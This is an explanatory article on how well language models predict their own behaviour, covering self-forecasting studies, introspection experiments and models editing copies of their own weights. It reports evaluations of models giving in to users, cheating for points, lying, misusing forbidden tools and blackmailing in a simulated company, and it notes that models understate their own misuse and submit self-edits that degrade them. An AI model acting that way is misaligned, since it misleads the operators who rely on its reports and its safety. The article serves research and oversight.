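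Ganguly claims that an agent can't compute its own prediction horizon for arbitrary chaotic environments. This is plausible, because similar questions about all possible programs have no general solution, but the preprint only sketches a proof. It relates the problem to halting without showing how to turn a given program into a chaotic environment whose horizon would reveal whether the program stops. It also argues that some agent must face a true but unprovable statement about its own accuracy, but this doesn't follow from the premise that there are infinitely many possible agents.

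Ganguly's claim is about arbitrary environments, so an agent that can estimate λ and C for one known environment can still calculate an approximate horizon from Ganguly's formula. Chaos is a different obstacle from the diagonal argument, because the reversing program defeats even a predictor with perfect information.

The preprint concludes that long chains of reasoning "inevitably degrade", even in highly capable systems. The proof sketch does not establish this, and Ganguly describes the link to language models as illustrative, not empirical. An agent could instead estimate its horizon by comparing its past forecasts with what happened, much as experimenters now compare language models' forecasts of their own answers with their actual answers.

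## Language models asked to predict their own behaviour

The theorems about self-prediction rule out a perfect forecast for every program, but a system could still predict its own behaviour correctly most of the time. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested how well language models do this. Their forecasts were poor, and most of their accuracy seemed to come from knowing how AI assistants behave in general. The study is a September 2026 preprint that nobody has replicated.

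### How often does a model give in?

One of the nine evaluations measures sycophancy, defined here as the tendency to abandon a correct answer when a user disagrees. The model answers 20 multiple-choice questions in each of 57 subjects. Whenever it answers correctly, a scripted user insists that another option is correct. The model's sycophancy rate for each subject is the share of its correct answers that it then abandons.

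Blandfort and Pawar also described this situation to the model and asked in how many cases out of 100 it would change its answer. They scored the forecasts by their correlation with the measured rates across subjects, where 1 means that forecasts and rates rise and fall exactly together and 0 means that they are unrelated. Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, forecast 0 percent for every subject. It scored 0 because a constant forecast can't identify the subjects on which the model gives in more often.

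When Llama saw the exact questions and the user's objections, the correlation between its forecasts and its actual behaviour reached 0.20. This may reflect general knowledge of AI assistants rather than self-knowledge. For example, Llama could correctly forecast that it gives in more often on philosophy than on arithmetic if it had learned only that AI assistants tend to do this.

The researchers therefore asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general". If a model has information specific to itself, its forecasts should be better when the question is about itself. Another control used only the average rate at which the other models gave in on each subject. For Llama, this average had a correlation of 0.37, almost twice that of its own best forecasts.

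### Results across nine evaluations

The other evaluations cover knowledge, demographic bias, cheating for points, lying under pressure, misuse of forbidden tools, and harmful acts such as blackmail in a simulated company. Two more measure how often a simulated airline agent breaks the airline's rules and how often it transfers a customer to a human. Blandfort and Pawar tested nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning before the answer, for twelve entries in total.

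| Source of the forecast | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same question about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model, shown its own results in other situations | 0.19 |
| A different model, shown the same results | 0.28 |
| The model, shown the exact questions | 0.24 |
| The exact questions, asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
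| Other models' forecasts about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' average measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Seeing the exact questions helped models forecast their own behaviour, but it helped just as much when they forecast the behaviour of AI agents in general. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error. In a separate test, six models each read their own record and those of the other five, and reading their own gave them no special advantage. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.24 when a model read its own record and 0.25 when it read another's.

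The results behind the figure of 0.53 vary widely between evaluations. Other models' behaviour predicted cheating for points very well, with a correlation of 0.89, but was useless for the airline's rules, at -0.09. Models differ most on those rules, so self-knowledge could help a model's forecasts most there, but the correlation for its own forecasts was only 0.11. This is weak evidence because the test covered only seven tasks per model and showed the model only the start of each conversation.

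After controlling for other models' behaviour, a model's forecasts from the exact questions still correlated weakly with its own behaviour (0.12, 95 percent interval 0.05 to 0.20). This may reflect some self-knowledge, or general knowledge that the average of the other models doesn't capture.

Asking models about "you" rather than AI agents in general changed the level of their forecasts. Where a high rate is harmful, their plain forecasts for themselves were 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general. On knowledge questions, where a high rate is good, they were 7 points higher. In the evaluation of forbidden tools, models understated their own rates by 42 points on average. Operators therefore have little reason to rely on a model's assurance that it would not misuse a tool.

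Larger models were not detectably better at predicting their own behaviour. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the correlation between plain self-reports and actual behaviour was 0.02 higher for larger models than for smaller ones. The 95 percent interval runs from -0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement with size is still possible.

### Training a model on its own record

Blandfort and Pawar then trained four models to predict their own tendency to answer "yes" regardless of what the "yes" meant. They measured this tendency across 151 categories of question, trained each model on its own measured rates, and asked for forecasts in categories left out of the training. All four models' forecasts improved. For example, the correlation between DeepSeek V4 Flash's forecasts and its measured rates rose from -0.17 to 0.72.

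However, the training also changed the behaviour that the models were learning to predict. After training, Qwen2.5-72B's forecasts matched its old behaviour better than its new behaviour, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.85. The paper's text gives Llama as the main example of this, but its table shows the opposite for Llama. Gemma 4's behaviour changed much less, and its forecasts matched its old and new behaviour almost equally well.

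A self-modifying system that stores a description of itself in its weights changes itself in the process, so the description may be out of date. It can measure the new version and train again, but this is another rewrite and may make the new description out of date too. Unlike the reversing program, the trained model doesn't act to contradict its own forecast. The description could eventually become accurate if each round of training changes behaviour less than the last.

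A system could instead keep its test results in a file and consult them without retraining. But the file would still describe the old version after any other rewrite, much as an archive's stored scores became misleading when the permission rules changed.

### Evidence that models can look inward

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict properties of their own answers, and claimed that models have privileged access to themselves. According to Geiping's *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026), models in such studies predicted their own behaviour better than outside models did. Blandfort and Pawar consider this comparison too weak, because the outside model had learned from a limited number of the first model's answers and might have done as well with more.

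In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, looked for more direct evidence by changing the activations of the company's Claude models. Activations are the numbers that pass between a network's layers as it runs. To obtain a pattern for "all caps", Lindsey recorded the activations for a text in capital letters and subtracted those for a comparison text. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

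In one trial with an injected concept, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an unexpected thought related to loudness or shouting. It had not yet written anything that could have revealed the concept, so it can't have inferred the concept from its own text. At the best injection layer and strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the injected concept about 20 percent of the time.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's answer where it didn't belong. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to the activations that came before the word, the model accepted the word as intended. This suggests that the model's reply depended on its earlier activations as well as on the text.

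Lindsey stresses that such introspection usually fails and that injected patterns don't occur in normal use. Models also added unverifiable details about their supposed experience.

Geiping trains models to answer checkable questions about their own processing. In many current models, some layers are divided into "experts", only a few of which process each word. One question is which expert in a certain layer ranked highest for a given word. With 256 experts, a random guess would be right one time in 256. Geiping reports that models can learn to answer such questions.

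Geiping also recommends taking the correct answers from the current weights throughout training, because an answer recorded earlier may be false after the next update. This addresses the problem Blandfort and Pawar found, that the correct answers change during training. It is much harder to do for sycophancy, because measuring how often a model gives in takes over a thousand questions, whereas a program can read an expert's rank directly.

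### How both findings can be true

Lindsey and Geiping ask about what happens inside a model during a particular run, and Binder and colleagues ask about the model's answer to one prompt. Blandfort and Pawar ask how often a model behaves a certain way across many situations. A person may likewise know what they are about to say but have little idea how often they interrupt others.

Blandfort and Pawar tested this distinction by training four models with Binder's method on 30,000 examples. Llama 3.3's accuracy at predicting properties of its next answer rose from 45.8 to 73.6 percent, but the correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour across situations barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. The other three models showed the same pattern.

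One hypothesis is that information about a model's next answer is already present in the activations that produce it, so training only has to connect that information to the model's report, whereas no single run contains the rate at which the model behaves a certain way across hundreds of situations. Researchers could test this by searching an open model's activations for information about its own rates.

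An operator who has to approve a rewrite usually needs to know how often the successor will behave in certain ways, for instance whether it will break a rule more often than the current version. Current models' ability to notice an injected thought does little to help them predict this.

### Running a copy instead of asking

A system can also make a changed copy of itself, run it and count the results. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave language models the tools to do this. The Rio Times article on a model that edited its own weights is based on this preprint.

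The main model was Qwen3.5 with 27 billion weights. In each session, it received its graded answers to practice maths problems and could write short programs to change the weights of a copy of itself. The software blocked ordinary training. The model kept running on its original weights and could request 20 runs. A run could have the original and the edited copy answer the same problems from the same random seeds. In the main series of sessions, the software also tested the chosen edit once on reserved problems. The model then decided whether to submit or withdraw the edit.

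An earlier session, without this final test, shows how running a copy can correct a plausible mistake. In that session, 80.5 percent of the model's answers ran out of space, but 96 percent of the finished ones were correct. So the model searched its activations for a pattern that separated unfinished from finished answers, and weakened that pattern in a late layer. In one test, this change corrected one answer and made six others wrong.

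After several failures, the model weakened the pattern by 5 percent in an early layer, which improved the results in all three tests. On new problems, this edit raised accuracy from 57.2 to 58.3 percent.

The main series produced larger gains. The model withdrew its edit in five of the eight sessions and submitted it in the other three. On the same 490 new problems, the edit from session 2 raised accuracy to 61.3 percent, and the edit from session 8 raised it to 63.8 percent. Both gains are much too large to be due to luck, even allowing for eight attempts.

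The edit from session 8 increased one setting by 0.5 in every layer of a certain type, and fewer answers then reached the length limit. On one problem, the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times before reaching that limit. The edit may therefore have helped the model finish its answers more than it improved its mathematics.

Fan and colleagues report that the accuracy of the model in use "only rises" over the eight sessions. But the edits didn't accumulate, because each edit the model submitted replaced the previous one. Three unrelated edits of different quality would come in order from worst to best one time in six by chance. No edited model made the next edit, and the researchers leave testing that for future work.

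### When running a copy doesn't help

Three smaller models from the same family failed despite having the same tools. About 90 percent of the 2-billion-weight model's code produced errors. It never ran a copy and described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights".

The 4-billion-parameter model ran 17 comparisons. In each one, the original solved 40 to 50 percent of the problems and the edited copy solved none. The model still kept adding edits and withdrew them only at the end of the session.

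The 9-billion-weight model tested its edits only on problems that the original had already failed, so the tests couldn't reveal any loss of accuracy. It submitted an edit that cut accuracy on new problems from 47.5 percent to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that models' ability to rewrite themselves emerges with size, but each smaller model had only one complete session on its own weights.

Even the largest model missed faults that its own edit introduced. In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues overwrote part of one weight matrix in a copy of the model, and the copy then solved no problems. The intact model found the damaged matrix and limited its extreme values, but it also changed 19 undamaged matrices. With all these changes, the copy solved 33 percent of new problems, compared with 58.5 percent for the intact model. When the researchers applied only the change to the damaged matrix,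 the copy solved 55 percent.

The other 19 changes had therefore lowered performance by 22 percentage points. The model's tests compared the repaired copy with the damaged one, which solved almost nothing, so the repair looked like a success even though it had also done harm.

Running a copy is also a poor guide to a model's behaviour if the tests differ too much from real use. Blandfort and Pawar had another model write new scenarios from a description of each situation, and used the tested model's behaviour in them as a forecast. The average correlation was 0.14, lower than the 0.24 from asking the model about the exact questions. The correlation was much higher, at 0.56, in the evaluation that included blackmail.

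Fan and colleagues took their practice problems and final test problems from the same collection, so success on the practice problems was a good predictor of success on the test. But the model chose its edits using only maths problems, which couldn't show whether an edit also made it more likely to give in to a mistaken user. Fan and colleagues recommend evaluating every rewritten model for safety as well as task performance, and having a person approve it before anyone uses it.
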